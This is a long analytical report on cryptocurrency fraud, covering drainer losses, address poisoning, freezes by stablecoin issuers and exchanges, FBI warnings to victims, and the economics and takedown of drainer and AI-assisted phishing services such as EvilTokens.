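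Scam Sniffer's starting figure, its total for 2023, seems about right. Using their own method, Chen and colleagues found about $259 million of losses on Ethereum from fraudulent permissions and NFT sales over 300 days of that year. Scam Sniffer's total covers more days and more blockchains, so the two counts are reasonably close.

In its report on 2024, Scam Sniffer attributed the low losses at the end of the year to improved security. The company supplies wallets with protection, so it has an interest in this explanation. It says it prevented more than 2.5 million suspicious transactions that year. These were not all separate thefts, because a person may attempt the same transaction several times and some of the warnings will have been wrong.

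The yearly totals also hide when the fall happened.

| Period | Losses | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | $187.2 million | 175,000 |
| April to September 2024 | $257 million | 90,000 |
| October to December 2024 | $51 million | 30,000 |
| January to March 2025 | $21.94 million | 22,654 |
| April to June 2025 | $17.78 million | 20,974 |
| July to September 2025 | $31.04 million | 39,886 |
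| October to December 2025 | $13.09 million | 22,592 |

The victim counts for 2024 are approximate, because the three periods add up to 295,000, not 332,000. Even so, most of the fall had clearly happened by the end of 2024. An average quarter in 2025 had about 26,500 victims, slightly fewer than the last quarter of 2024. Any explanation therefore has to fit the spring and summer of 2024, and a defence that wallets adopted in 2025 would have come too late to explain most of the fall.

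Fewer very large thefts explain part of the drop in losses. In 2024, 30 thefts of more than $1 million totaled $171 million, and the two largest accounted for about half of that. In 2025, there were 11, totaling $22.98 million. This decrease accounts for about 36% of the overall fall. Losses from all other thefts still dropped by 81%, from $323 million to about $61 million.

Scam Sniffer attributes the changes during 2025 mainly to market activity. When prices rise, more people trade and claim tokens, so more of them come across a drainer. The highest losses of 2025 came in the third quarter, during the year's strongest rally in ether. But the pattern is loose, because losses and the number of victims both fell slightly in the second quarter, when Scam Sniffer describes the market as recovering.

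A quiet market cannot fully explain the fall in drainer losses, because losses also fell between two busy periods. Scam Sniffer links the heavy losses of early 2024 to a record bitcoin price and a rise in activity. During the rally of July to September 2025, drainers had 77% fewer victims and took 83% less money than in early 2024. The two rallies may have drawn in different people, so the comparison removes only some of the market's influence.

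Changes at other stages of the fraud chain may also have helped reduce the number of victims. Pink, a drainer service with 28% of the market, announced its exit in May 2024, although its rival Inferno absorbed that share. In July the social network X removed more fake accounts, and Scam Sniffer then detected far fewer accounts impersonating crypto projects. Both events happened while the number of victims was falling, and neither depended on wallets.

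Another possibility is that thieves switched to stealing private keys. Scam Sniffer raises this in both of its yearly reports, and its drainer count would miss such thefts. If they did switch, the fall in drainer losses overstates how much crypto owners gained.

Recent figures on large thefts give this idea some support. CertiK's *Hack3D H1 2026 Report* (2026) counts $1.32 billion in losses from 344 crypto security incidents in the first half of 2026. Wallet compromise was the costliest type of incident, according to The Defiant's *CertiK Says H1 2026 Web3 Losses Topped $1.31B* (2026). In November 2026, eleven wallet breaches cost $207.6 million, or 77% of the losses CertiK counted that month, according to Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026).

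But those eleven breaches averaged about $19 million, while the average drainer victim in 2025 lost $790. Gangs that used to take small sums from thousands of people have not necessarily switched to robbing companies. CertiK's category also includes the Bybit theft, in which the attackers deceived the people who signed. Beosin, which classifies incidents differently, found that leaked keys led to losses of $99.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. A count of small key thefts from ordinary users would be a better test than either firm's total.

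Wallet defences plausibly explain part of the decline, since the number of victims fell so far between two active markets, but the totals cannot show how much. Wallet makers could measure a new check's effect by comparing losses among similar customers before and after introducing it, ideally giving it to a random half of customers first.

### The start of 2026

Drainer losses rose again in January 2026, by 207% to about $6.3 million, according to Scam Sniffer figures in BeInCrypto's *Crypto Phishing Losses Jump 200% as Attackers Shift Focus to High-Value Wallets* (2026). The rise was less alarming than the percentage makes it look, because December had been the lowest month of 2025, at $2.04 million, and January's losses were still 39% below those of January 2025. Monthly losses also more than doubled twice in 2025, in July and November, and fell back each time.

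Beosin called phishing through EIP-7702 one of the most critical risks to wallets in the first half of 2026. Its loss totals leave out minor phishing cases, so they can't be used to extend Scam Sniffer's series, but they do suggest that deceiving high-value targets pays well. Beosin attributes $630 million of losses in those six months to social engineering (manipulating people), including $282 million from one wealthy holder.

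### Stolen keys

A thief who has the private key can sign with different software, so the owner's wallet never receives a request. None of the defences described above help in this case, including revocation, because the thief can sign a new permission.

Malware can also remove the warnings by replacing the wallet. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a website, found by HP between April and June 2026, that offered a fake AI trading agent. The download looked for any of seven browser wallets, including MetaMask, and substituted a copy that showed the familiar unlock screen and sent the owner's password to the attacker. Browser makers and security software have a better chance of stopping this than the wallet maker, whose program is no longer running.

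Stolen keys also make the evidence on delegation harder to interpret. In *Who Swept My ETH?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 6.68 million delegations on Ethereum from May 2025 to February 2026. They classed 4.67 million, or 70%, as malicious because the code would forward any incoming ether to an attacker. The researchers link some of these delegations to leaked keys, so the total is not a count of phishing alone. Attackers targeted 4,050 of 4,189 accounts with publicly leaked keys during a surge in October 2025.

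The account holders themselves submitted only 81 of the malicious delegations. The others need not have involved stolen keys, because a thief can also submit an authorisation that a deceived owner signed. Attackers delegated the same accounts repeatedly, so the 4.67 million delegations covered about 608,000 accounts. Only 5,745 of those accounts had lost ether, a total of 123 ether worth a few hundred thousand dollars. Li and colleagues did not count stolen tokens, so the full loss is higher, but the number of malicious delegations is a poor guide to the harm.

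Keys held by companies can be worth far more than those held by individuals. On 29 October 2026, attackers emptied wallets belonging to the exchange Binance, using delegations with valid signatures, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. Binance's incident report, which Onchain Diary summarises, puts the theft at $6.34 billion, about 75 times what drainers took in all of 2025. The attackers had compromised engineers' computers, partly through a fake job interview, and could then issue transactions from Binance's systems, so a clearer warning on a customer's screen would not have stopped them.

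### Copied addresses

In address poisoning, the victim intends to make a payment but sends it to the wrong address. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after a standard prefix, and many wallets display only its beginning and end. The thief creates an address that resembles one the victim has paid before, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history, for instance by sending a tiny payment. The victim later copies that address from the history and sends the money to the thief.

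*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 56 million poisoning attempts between November 2022 and May 2025. Only 4,209 payments went to the thieves' addresses, about one for every 13,000 attempts, but they were worth $166 million. That is roughly $66 million a year, not far below what drainers took in 2025. A single payment in May 2024 accounted for about $70 million of the $166 million. The victim first sent what may have been a test payment to the correct address, then sent the full amount to an address with the same first four and last six characters.

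Scam Sniffer's drainer totals exclude losses from address poisoning because no phishing website is involved. In January 2026, one victim of address poisoning lost $12.25 million, almost twice what drainers took from all their victims that month. BeInCrypto reported that the wallet provider Safe Labs had identified a coordinated campaign of about 5,000 malicious addresses.

A wallet can check a new address against the owner's payment history and warn when its first and last characters match those of an address used before, although it cannot determine which one the owner meant. Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison to find these thefts. This warning should be easier to heed than one about an approval, because the victim has no reason to want the lookalike address. Wallets can also hide worthless incoming payments and display the whole address.

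### Willing payments

A clearer wallet screen would not help a romance-baiting victim, who intends to pay the address it shows. The wallet could still check that address against a blocklist, but scammers can give each victim a new address.

Many of these victims pay straight from an exchange account. The exchange signs the transaction with its own key, so it has to make the check that a wallet would have made. It also has information that most wallets lack, such as the customer's identity, how quickly the money arrived from a bank, and whether other customers have paid the same address.

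## The case for freezing the money at exchanges and stablecoin issuers

Wallet drainers and romance scams take money in different ways, but both leave the thief with crypto to spend. Turning it into ordinary money usually involves an exchange, a stablecoin or both. Freezing the money at that stage works whether or not AI wrote the lure, and whether the victim signed a malicious request or sent the money willingly.

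Stablecoins make up about 84% of the payments to fraudsters that TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto, has verified, up from 70% in 2024. So in most fraud, there is a period when an issuer could freeze the money wherever it sits on the ledger. The ledger is public, so the thief can't move the money without leaving a record. But somebody has to recognise the stolen money and reach the right company before the thief moves it on.

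### From a reported address to a freeze

Tracing usually starts with an address or transaction that a victim reports, and investigators can then follow the money from one address to the next. Fortune (2025) describes a US Secret Service case that began when a stranger blackmailed a teenager in Idaho for $300. He paid twice before going to the police. Analysts combined his screenshots and receipts with blockchain data and followed the payments to another American teenager, whom the criminals had coerced into passing money on. The money then went to an account that had handled about $4.1 million in nearly 6,000 transactions, and many other victims may have paid into it. Because the second teenager was also a victim, investigators can't assume that everyone who handled the money is a thief.

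Investigators also try to work out which addresses the same people control. In a study of address poisoning, Dau and colleagues looked for patterns in how scammers operate, such as funding their addresses from the same source or using the same contracts. Individual addresses tended to show the same patterns over time, which suggests that software was running them. Grouping addresses this way can expose some that no victim has reported, but the groupings are inferred and can be wrong. Tracing on the ledger also stops at a large exchange, because the exchange pools its customers' deposits. Only the exchange's records show whose account received the money.

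The exchange therefore needs to know that stolen money is on its way. TRM Labs' *What is Beacon Network?* describes a shared alert system. Verified investigators at exchanges, police forces and security firms flag an address, and software traces the money from that address. When the money reaches a member exchange, the exchange gets an alert and can hold the deposit before the customer withdraws it. Basic membership is free for verified exchanges, but the system can't stop money at a business that hasn't joined.

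An exchange has the keys to its deposits, so it can hold one by refusing to process the withdrawal. A stablecoin issuer can instead block transfers on the ledger itself. DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* explains that Tether, which issues USDT, can activate a function in the token's contract that stops a chosen address from sending or receiving USDT. The thief still has the private key, but the contract rejects the transfer. The freeze covers only USDT, so the thief can still move any ether at the same address.

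An issuer may not need to wait for a court order before freezing funds. In a case involving about $225 million, Tether and the exchange OKX spent months analysing the flow of funds and told US authorities where the money was. The Secret Service then asked for a freeze, and Tether voluntarily froze the money, according to Blockworks' *Tether says it froze $225M in USDT following DOJ collaboration*.

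### One theft, hour by hour

Suppose a romance-baiting victim pays $50,000 and the scammers move it within 48 hours, as TRM Labs says many fraud networks now do. The exact times in this example are invented.

| Hour | Event | Who can still stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The victim asks the bank to send $50,000 to their own exchange account | The bank, until it releases the payment |
| 2 | The money arrives and the victim buys stablecoins | The victim's exchange |
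| 3 | The exchange sends the stablecoins to the scammers' address | The stablecoin issuer |
| 20 | The scammers combine them with other victims' money at a new address | The issuer, if somebody has traced them |
| 40 | The scammers swap the stablecoins for ether | Nobody |
| 60 | The ether reaches an account at a second exchange | The second exchange, if it recognises the money |
| 62 | The scammers sell the ether and withdraw the proceeds to a bank | The receiving bank |
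| 90 | The victim tries to withdraw the "profits", fails and calls the police | Perhaps the receiving bank, if the money is still there |

A drainer theft joins this sequence at hour 3, when the thief receives the stolen tokens. If no issuer can freeze those tokens, the first chance to stop the money comes when it reaches an exchange.

The chance of a freeze falls and then rises again as the money moves. At hour 40, the issuer can no longer stop the scammers because the stablecoins now belong to whoever supplied the ether, and freezing them would punish that person instead. Nobody can freeze the ether at hour 50, but an exchange can at hour 60.

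The victim reports the fraud after most of these chances have passed, as often happens in romance-baiting, but the report can still protect someone else. Scammers often reuse the same wallets and cash-out routes for many victims, according to a Chainalysis study summarised in AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale*. If an earlier victim had reported the scammers' address, the exchange could have refused the payment at hour 3.

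Other published figures suggest there is often much less time. When TRM Labs launched the Beacon Network, it said the chance to act often lasts "minutes, not days", according to Crowdfund Insider's *TRM Labs Introduces Beacon Network*. In a chapter republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis reports that the fastest type of laundering service took an average of 1.6 minutes to clear very large transfers in late 2025. That time is counted from when the launderer receives the money, which may be days after the theft. None of these figures measures the delay between a victim's report and a freeze. Exchanges and issuers could publish that delay, because they know when each request arrived and when they acted.

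Stablecoin issuers can freeze money quickly. After the theft from Binance in October 2026, Tether and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $2.3 billion within hours, according to Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. That equals about 36% of what the hackers took, but the share of the stolen money that was frozen must be lower, because some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. Binance is also the world's largest exchange. A person who has lost $50,000 can't expect such a fast response, and may not realise for weeks that they have been defrauded.

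### Frozen, seized and returned

A freeze stops money from moving but doesn't change who owns it. In a seizure, the authorities take control of the money, usually under a warrant. The US government then usually has to win a forfeiture case, in which a court gives it ownership, before it can pay victims through a separate process called remission. This takes months at best and often years (Stone 2026, *US Has Restrained $938M in Scam Crypto*).

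The $225 million case gives an idea of the work involved. The U.S. Department of Justice filed a forfeiture complaint for that amount, apparently covering the money Tether had frozen. Investigators had linked more than 400 suspected victims to the laundering network, and the complaint described millions of dollars in losses among them. If those losses were only millions, most of the $225 million still had no named owner when the government filed. The Secret Service and its partners hoped to return the money "eventually".

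Victims in that case can use an FBI website to check whether the address they paid matches. If it does, they need to support a formal petition with evidence such as exchange records, bank statements and proof that they owned the wallet. This will be much easier for victims who kept records and complained early than for those who were too ashamed to tell anybody.

The same process applies to small sums. On 16 November 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered the forfeiture of $674,469.58 from a romance-baiting scam, and victims could then seek their money, according to CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026).

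News reports often present frozen money as if the victims already had it. In March 2026, agencies from Britain, the United States and Canada froze $12 million in Operation Atlantic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Atlantic Seizes $12m in Crypto Losses* calls this a seizure in its headline. SC Media UK's *Global cryptocurrency scam impacting over 20K crypto wallets disrupted* reports that the agencies returned the $12 million to more than 3,000 victims. But according to the agencies' results, as given in WCBM's *$12M Frozen, $33M Under Investigation in Global Crypto Sweep*, returning the money was the purpose of the freeze. The 3,000 were the victims investigators had contacted.

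Sources have described the largest US total in different ways. It comes from the Scam Center Strike Force, which brings together prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service to fight crypto fraud from Southeast Asia. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the unit in 2025, it said the unit had "seized and forfeited" $401.7 million. A later total of $580 million also included assets frozen mid-transfer, according to CryptoSlate. By the time the total passed $800 million, The Block's *US seeks forfeiture of $25 million in crypto tied to global fraud* described the money as "recovered". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force* page now lists $1.08 billion as "restrained", which means only that nobody can move it.

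That $1.08 billion equals about 15% of the crypto investment losses people reported to the FBI for 2025. That percentage is not a recovery rate, because the restrained money may include thefts from earlier years and from people in other countries. The share that victims receive will be smaller if some never petition or can't prove their losses.

FBI agent Jason Merz had called about 60 victims of crypto investment scams, and only one had recovered any money, according to WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*. Some of the others may have been paid since, because their cases were fairly recent. Still, the size of a freeze, even one worth hundreds of millions of dollars, is a poor guide to whether an individual victim will get money back.

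### Finding victims through a thief's address

Approval phishing, or theft through a fraudulent token approval, gives investigators an unusual chance to act before the money leaves the victim's wallet. If they identify an address used to rob one person, they can search the ledger for everyone else who has given it an approval. Some of those people will not have lost anything yet and can still revoke the approval.

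Chainalysis tried this with exchanges and police in Operation Spincaster, which began with a pilot in Canada in March 2024. Seventeen exchanges and 12 public agencies across six countries took part, according to The Record's *Crypto experts, law enforcement shut down network stealing billions through 'approval phishing'*. They followed more than 7,000 leads related to about $162 million in losses, and Chainalysis said investigators used the leads to close accounts and seize funds.

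The $162 million is what victims had lost, not what the operation saved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Launches Public-Private Plans to Crack Down on Crypto Scams* describes the clearest saving, in which a single call from investigators led one victim to revoke the approval before the scammer could take a six-figure sum. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it does.

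Operation Atlantic applied the same idea on a larger scale. Investigators and private companies worked together for one week at the London headquarters of Britain's National Crime Agency, which announced that they identified more than 20,000 victims. One British victim is thought to have lost more than £52,000. TRM Labs traced funds alongside the officers, and one of its cases involved a network responsible for more than $15 million in losses.

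The 20,000 "victims" in the headlines were wallet addresses linked to victims, according to the agencies' joint results, and one person can have several addresses. The agencies also identified $45 million in stolen crypto, which some reports add to the $12 million the agencies froze. But the joint results describe a further $33 million under investigation, so the $45 million seems to include the frozen money. On that reading, investigators froze about 27% of what they found. That share is high, but it excludes thefts they never traced.

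The warnings may have saved more money than the freezes. Investigators contacted more than 3,000 victims during the operation, and any who still had an active approval could revoke it. Chen and colleagues found that many victims never revoke an approval on their own, so a phone call could have helped many of them. The agencies have not said how many victims revoked approvals after being contacted, but anyone with the list of addresses could find out from the ledger by comparing warned victims with those investigators could not reach.

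According to the National Crime Agency, officers and British crypto firms continue to phone and email people who may be at risk, and anyone who doubts a call can check the officer's identity through a separate number. Officers never offer to recover money, which helps victims tell them apart from recovery scammers.

### How much issuers and exchanges freeze

Tether says it has frozen more than $4.4 billion worldwide, including $2.1 billion with US authorities, and supported more than 2,300 cases, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. These totals cover crime in general. In the freeze that prompted the announcement, Tether worked with the US sanctions office to block $344 million at two addresses, but did not specify what the owners had allegedly done.

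A more recent figure comes from the law firm EMM Legal, whose *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether froze more than $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses over twelve months. That is equivalent to 16% of the scam payments Chainalysis counted for 2025, or 6% of the $35 billion TRM Labs counted. The share for fraud must be lower, because some of the frozen money came from other crimes. But even a few per cent of scam payments would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, several times what drainers took in 2025.

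The average freeze in that period was about $460,000 per address, nearly 600 times the average drainer victim's loss in 2025. Tether is unlikely to investigate a single loss that small. A victim of a small theft has a better chance of having the money frozen if the thief combines it with other victims' money and an investigator traces the total.

An issuer that freezes money may be unable or unwilling to return it. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* (Woodman, 2026) reports that Wisconsin state prosecutors charged Circle with a misdemeanour for allegedly refusing to comply with a warrant to recover a scam victim's assets. New York authorities also accuse Circle of refusing to help recover funds. Circle says that it lacked the technical capability to carry out the Wisconsin order, that the court had no jurisdiction, and that prosecutors ignored its attempts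 to find another way to compensate the victim.

Whether or not Circle wins, the case exposes a weakness in the argument that stablecoins are easy to recover. Issuers write their own contracts, so they differ in what they can do with frozen tokens. Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025, according to EMM Legal. Destroying tokens deprives the thief of the money, but the victim gets nothing unless Tether also issues replacements. EMM Legal also reports that Tether has unfrozen only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blocked. Tether may make few mistakes, or innocent owners may find a freeze hard to challenge.

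Exchanges have frozen less through the Beacon Network, the shared alert system that TRM Labs runs. The network has helped to freeze more than $330 million since it began, which is less than 1% of the fraud that TRM Labs counted for 2025 alone. Members might have caught some of that money without it. In one case, investigators froze $1.5 million before the criminals could withdraw it. In another, they found $800,000 at a major exchange, and TRM Labs says that money is "on track" to return to victims. The network's total would be more informative if TRM Labs also reported how much flagged money reached members and left before they acted.

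### Stopping the payment on its way out

A bank or exchange can avoid most of these difficulties by stopping the victim's payment before it leaves. The money still belongs to the customer, so nobody needs to trace it, win a forfeiture case or decide which of 400 people should get it back.

In the example above, the victim's bank could have held the payment at hour 0, or the exchange could have held the withdrawal at hour 3. Chainalysis lists several warning signs for staff: a customer who has never bought crypto suddenly buys a large amount, gives explanations that sound scripted, or has a "mentor" who insists on immediate action. A pause of a day or two gives staff time to call the customer and reduces the scammer's control over the pace. But answers can sound scripted because scammers coach their victims, and a well-coached customer may persuade the bank to release the money.

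Many banks and exchanges score payments for risk and intervene above a certain score. Exchanges could measure whether holds work by comparing how often customers just above and just below that score later report fraud. The two groups should be similar except for the hold.

In Operation Level Up, the FBI warns victims directly. Agents use social media and public records of crypto transactions to find people in the middle of a scam, according to TribLive. They email first and then phone. The FBI has several times published the number of people it has warned and its estimate of the money they kept.

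| Period | People notified | Estimated savings | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to February 2025 (WMAR-2 News) | Over 5,000 | $318 million | About $64,000 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 (Orrick) | 6,475 | Nearly $401 million | About $62,000 |
| 2024 to April 2026 (IRS) | Almost 9,000 | $562 million | About $62,000 |
| Baltimore only, to February 2025 (WMAR-2 News) | About 100 | $6.5 million | About $65,000 |

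The averages are surprisingly similar. This is partly because the national counts overlap, but the average for the roughly 2,500 people notified after June 2025 is also about $64,000. In a group as small as Baltimore's, one person who had planned to send $1 million would raise the average by about $10,000. The FBI may therefore be applying a standard saving to each person instead of adding up what individuals had planned to send. If so, the total depends heavily on whether that standard figure is right, and counting more people doesn't test it.

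The warnings probably still save a lot of money, because most of the people warned had not realised they were victims. Merz told WMAR-2 News about victims who were about to take out a second mortgage or ask a parent for money. Even if the true average saving were only $10,000 per person, warning 9,000 people would have saved $90 million.

Some victims don't believe the warning. A woman whom WMAR-2 News calls Karen received an email from the FBI while she was still investing, and thought the email was the scam. She estimates she eventually put in more than $3 million. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up*, some victims continue dealing with the scammers even after reporting them. A hold works for as long as it lasts, even if the customer trusts the scammer more than the bank. But it also blocks honest customers from using their own money, which a phone call does not.

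FBI calls to victims and exchange holds on withdrawals would work better together. The FBI can see that a customer's payments are going to a known scam, but it has to persuade the customer to stop. The exchange may not know where earlier payments went, but it can stop the next one. If the FBI alerted the exchange and the victim at the same time, the exchange could hold withdrawals while an agent made contact.

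### Tokens that nobody can freeze

Most fraud payments arrive in stablecoins, and Tether has frozen billions of dollars. Thieves can escape an issuer's freeze by swapping stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer, so they have good reason to swap quickly. They may hold stablecoins anyway, partly because a stablecoin keeps its value while a gang collects money from many victims, whereas ether might lose a tenth of its value before the gang could sell it.

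The thief also still has to sell the ether after a swap. The ledger records the swap, so an investigator can usually follow the ether to the next exchange, where a hold is possible again. Freezing becomes harder, though, because it depends on one particular exchange recognising the money in time.

Mixers make tracing harder by pooling many users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them to withdrawals. Dau and colleagues followed the proceeds of address poisoning and estimated that $38.09 million, or about 23% of what the victims lost, entered the mixer Tornado Cash. Another $18.14 million, or 11%, went to other public services, including exchanges, where a company could sometimes have intervened. The rest may have stayed where it was or moved in ways the study's method did not follow.

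For these thieves, the mixer was about twice as popular as all the other services combined. This is poor evidence for the claim that every thief must eventually use a business that can freeze the money. But address poisoning is a technical crime, and its perpetrators probably know more about mixers than the average romance scammer. Tornado Cash users also dealt almost entirely in ether, while most fraud victims pay in stablecoins. The result suggests what other scammers could do if freezes became more common, but it doesn't measure what they do now.

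### Chinese-language laundering networks

Scammers can also hand the laundering to specialists. Chinese-language laundering networks received $16.1 billion in crypto in 2025, about a fifth of the $82 billion in laundering that Chainalysis identified, according to its figures in The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. The networks also serve hackers and human traffickers, so the $16.1 billion is not a total for fraud. Chainalysis declined to explain its method in detail to journalists, AML Intelligence (2026) reports, so outsiders can't check how it decided which wallets belonged to the networks.

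These networks launder just over 10% of the money stolen through romance-baiting. Their share has grown while the share going to centralised exchanges has steadily declined, and Chainalysis suggests that this may be because exchanges can freeze funds. If so, freezes are costing criminals money, which supports using them, but they are also pushing stolen money to launderers, where it is harder for an exchange to catch.

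The price of laundering gives a rough idea of how much freezes cost criminals. Buyers of openly criminal crypto sometimes pay 10–20% less than the normal rate, according to Chainalysis, partly because they might lose it to a seizure. A thief who accepts that discount on $50,000 still keeps at least $40,000. Freezing therefore makes each theft less profitable and will put some criminals off, but a romance scam that costs little to run would still be worthwhile after a 20% cut.

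Some laundered money later reaches accounts at mainstream exchanges, often in somebody else's name, and an exchange that recognises it can still place a hold on it. Chainalysis counted 1,799 active wallets in these laundering networks in 2025, which handled an average of about $9 million each. A well-timed freeze on one wallet could catch money from many victims, although the launderers can open a new one at almost no cost.

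Authorities have also tried to remove the marketplaces where launderers find their customers. The United States sanctioned Huione, a Cambodian group that ran one of the largest, Telegram removed some of its channels, and Cambodia revoked its licence. The launderers who had advertised there moved to other marketplaces.

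## The case for shutting down the services criminals rent

Besides hiring launderers, fraudsters can rent drainers, phishing pages, servers and translation software, and some gangs work from compounds that also supply the staff. A popular service may have thousands of customers, so closing it could stop thousands of frauds at once. If the police arrest a drainer's operators and shut down its servers, every affiliate loses the software, whereas arresting one affiliate stops only that person's thefts.

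The case for shutting down these services holds only if fraudsters depend on a few suppliers and can't easily find others. Drainer services are the best place to check this, because they divide their takings on a public ledger.

### How drainer services share the money

Most drainer services charge a share of each theft, typically 20% or 30% according to BlockSec's *Understanding Profit Sharing in the Inferno Drainer* (2024). When a victim signs a malicious request, a smart contract can split the stolen funds automatically, for example by sending $200 of a $1,000 theft to the operator and $800 to the affiliate. Neither criminal has to trust the other to pay, but the payment leaves a permanent record that they worked together.

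*Unmasking the Shadow Economy*, by Bowen He and colleagues, uses these records to map drainer services on Ethereum. BlockSec, the security firm where Bowen He did part of the research as an intern, summarises the results in *Inside Ethereum's Shadow Economy* (2025). The researchers used a method called snowball sampling. They started with known phishing addresses and looked for transactions that split stolen funds, each of which could reveal an operator, an affiliate and the contract that paid them. They then looked for other splits involving the same addresses, which led them to more affiliates and contracts, and repeated the search from there.

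| March 2023 to April 2025 | Total |
|---|---|
| Victims | 76,582 |
| Money stolen | $135 million |
| Operators' income | $23.1 million |
| Affiliates' income | $111.9 million |
| Operator accounts | 56 |
| Affiliate accounts | 6,087 |
| Profit-sharing contracts | 1,910 |
| Profit-sharing transactions | 87,077 |

Operators kept 17.1% of the money, although the most common split gave them 20%. Affiliates who stole the most may have paid a lower rate, which would fit the Security Alliance's (2025) finding that commission varies with how profitable an affiliate is.

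Affiliate accounts outnumbered operator accounts by about 109 to 1. The average operator account received about $412,000, compared with $18,400 for an affiliate account, so each operator account is a far more valuable target. But one person may control several accounts, so the 56 operator accounts could belong to far fewer people.

He and colleagues also grouped the accounts into nine families, each running its own drainer. Three of the families took 93.9% of the money.

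| Family | Stolen | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Inferno | $59.0 million | 43.7% |
| Angel | $53.1 million | 39.3% |
| Pink | $14.7 million | 10.9% |
| Six others combined | About $8.2 million | 6.1% |

If the police had closed Inferno and Angel at the start, and their affiliates had given up, 83% of these losses would not have happened. But affiliates had other services to choose from, and the operators seem to have used rewards to compete for their business. Inferno sorted its affiliates into tiers at $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million of profit, with better support and rewards at the top. It also periodically gave ether and bitcoin to its best performers, while Angel gave NFTs at random to high earners.

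### What the map leaves out

The $135 million is much lower than other estimates. Scam Sniffer counted $789 million in drainer losses across 2023 and 2024, almost six times as much. Its count covers more blockchains, but that can't explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues found about $259 million on Ethereum alone in 300 days of 2023.

The operators' reputations also suggest a larger total. Protos' *Pink Drainer ‘steps back from the grind’ after stealing $75M from victims* puts Pink's thefts at five times the amount He and colleagues traced. Inferno claimed to have taken more than $80 million by November 2023, but criminals have reason to exaggerate, since a large figure attracts affiliates. Snowball sampling can also miss a service that has no link to the starting addresses or pays its affiliates differently.

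Thefts missing from the study's data could make the market look more concentrated than it was. Scam Sniffer lists MS Drainer, Inferno and Pink as the major drainers of 2023, but MS is not among the study's top three families. The 93.9% figure is therefore less certain than it looks. Still, both sources describe a few services supplying most thieves with their tools, which is enough to support the case for shutting those services down.

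The map would be useful even if nobody were arrested. Public trackers such as Etherscan had flagged only 10.8% of the addresses in the study, so a wallet or exchange that relied on their labels would have missed the rest. An exchange that knew an operator's address could follow the splits to the affiliates and watch for their deposits.

The researchers also looked for drainer websites by monitoring public records of new website certificates for suspicious names, then checking the sites for files from the drainers' toolkits. They found and reported 32,819 sites, or about 586 per operator account. Even if all of these sites were taken down, the operators could supply the same software to new ones.

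### When drainer services closed

Several drainer services have announced closures. Monkey Drainer, which mostly stole expensive NFTs, shut down in February 2023 after $16.5 million in thefts. Inferno announced its closure that November, and Pink followed in May 2024. Protos reports that Pink predicted "no major impact on the scene" because another drainer would fill the gap.

Pink was largely right about its own customers, since Inferno, which had supposedly closed six months earlier, absorbed Pink's share of the market. A later report from Check Point Research, published in 2025, linked Inferno to more than 30,000 victim wallets and at least $9 million in losses over six months. That is about $300 per wallet, so criminals were still using the service to rob large numbers of ordinary users.

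A retirement announcement is weak evidence that a service has stopped. Its operators might only want less attention from the police, or they might hand the software to somebody else. Investigators can check whether the service is still running by looking for new profit-sharing transactions on the ledger.

These closures are also a poor test of what the police could achieve. The operators left by choice, kept their money and could return whenever they liked. Their affiliates lost a supplier but had no new reason to fear arrest. If the police seized a service's servers, they might obtain its records of affiliates. An affiliate who knew this would have more reason to quit than one whose supplier had retired.

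However, the business is lucrative enough to attract new suppliers. Inferno's operators made about $10 million in 26 months if they kept the average 17% cut of the thefts that He and colleagues traced to Inferno. Scam Sniffer reports that new drainers emerged in 2025, even though total losses fell by 83% that year. If people start drainer services while the market is shrinking, they would probably also start them after a police raid.

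### EvilTokens

The clearest recent example of police and companies closing an AI-powered service is EvilTokens, which helped criminals commit business email compromise. Its customers mainly targeted organisations. They broke into email accounts and used what they found to trick people into sending money, rather than draining wallets.

EvilTokens launched in February 2026 and sold subscriptions on Telegram for $1,500 up front and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). It supplied phishing pages and an AI assistant for writing phishing emails. Its most widely used trick got victims to approve the criminal's login themselves, without giving away a password.

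The service's AI tools then did work that had required patience and some knowledge of business. They translated and summarised a victim's emails, found discussions of payments, identified who could approve them, and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft says that searching a stolen inbox for opportunities used to take days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated the search, reducing it to minutes.

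Closing such a service deprives criminals of skill as well as software. A criminal who can't tell a supplier's invoice from a routine report may be unable to continue without the service's AI assistant. General-purpose models can also summarise email, but the criminal would have to get past their refusals and assemble the rest of the toolkit. EvilTokens sold everything in one package, and TRM Labs (2026) concludes that the service lowered the expertise needed for this kind of fraud.

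In September 2026 Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity non-profit for the health sector, used a US court case to seize 50 of the service's websites and disable another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, whom Microsoft alleges were operators. Both are on bail while the investigation continues. Microsoft believes others may also have supported the service, so the arrests may not have removed everyone who could rebuild it.

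EvilTokens also relied on several companies' AI models and on hosting and cloud services. OpenAI, Cloudflare and the crypto exchange Coinbase all helped with the investigation or the takedown, and TRM Labs traced the service's crypto towards the places where criminals cashed it out. An AI company that finds a service like this among its customers can cut off many criminals by closing one account, at least until the service switches to another provider.

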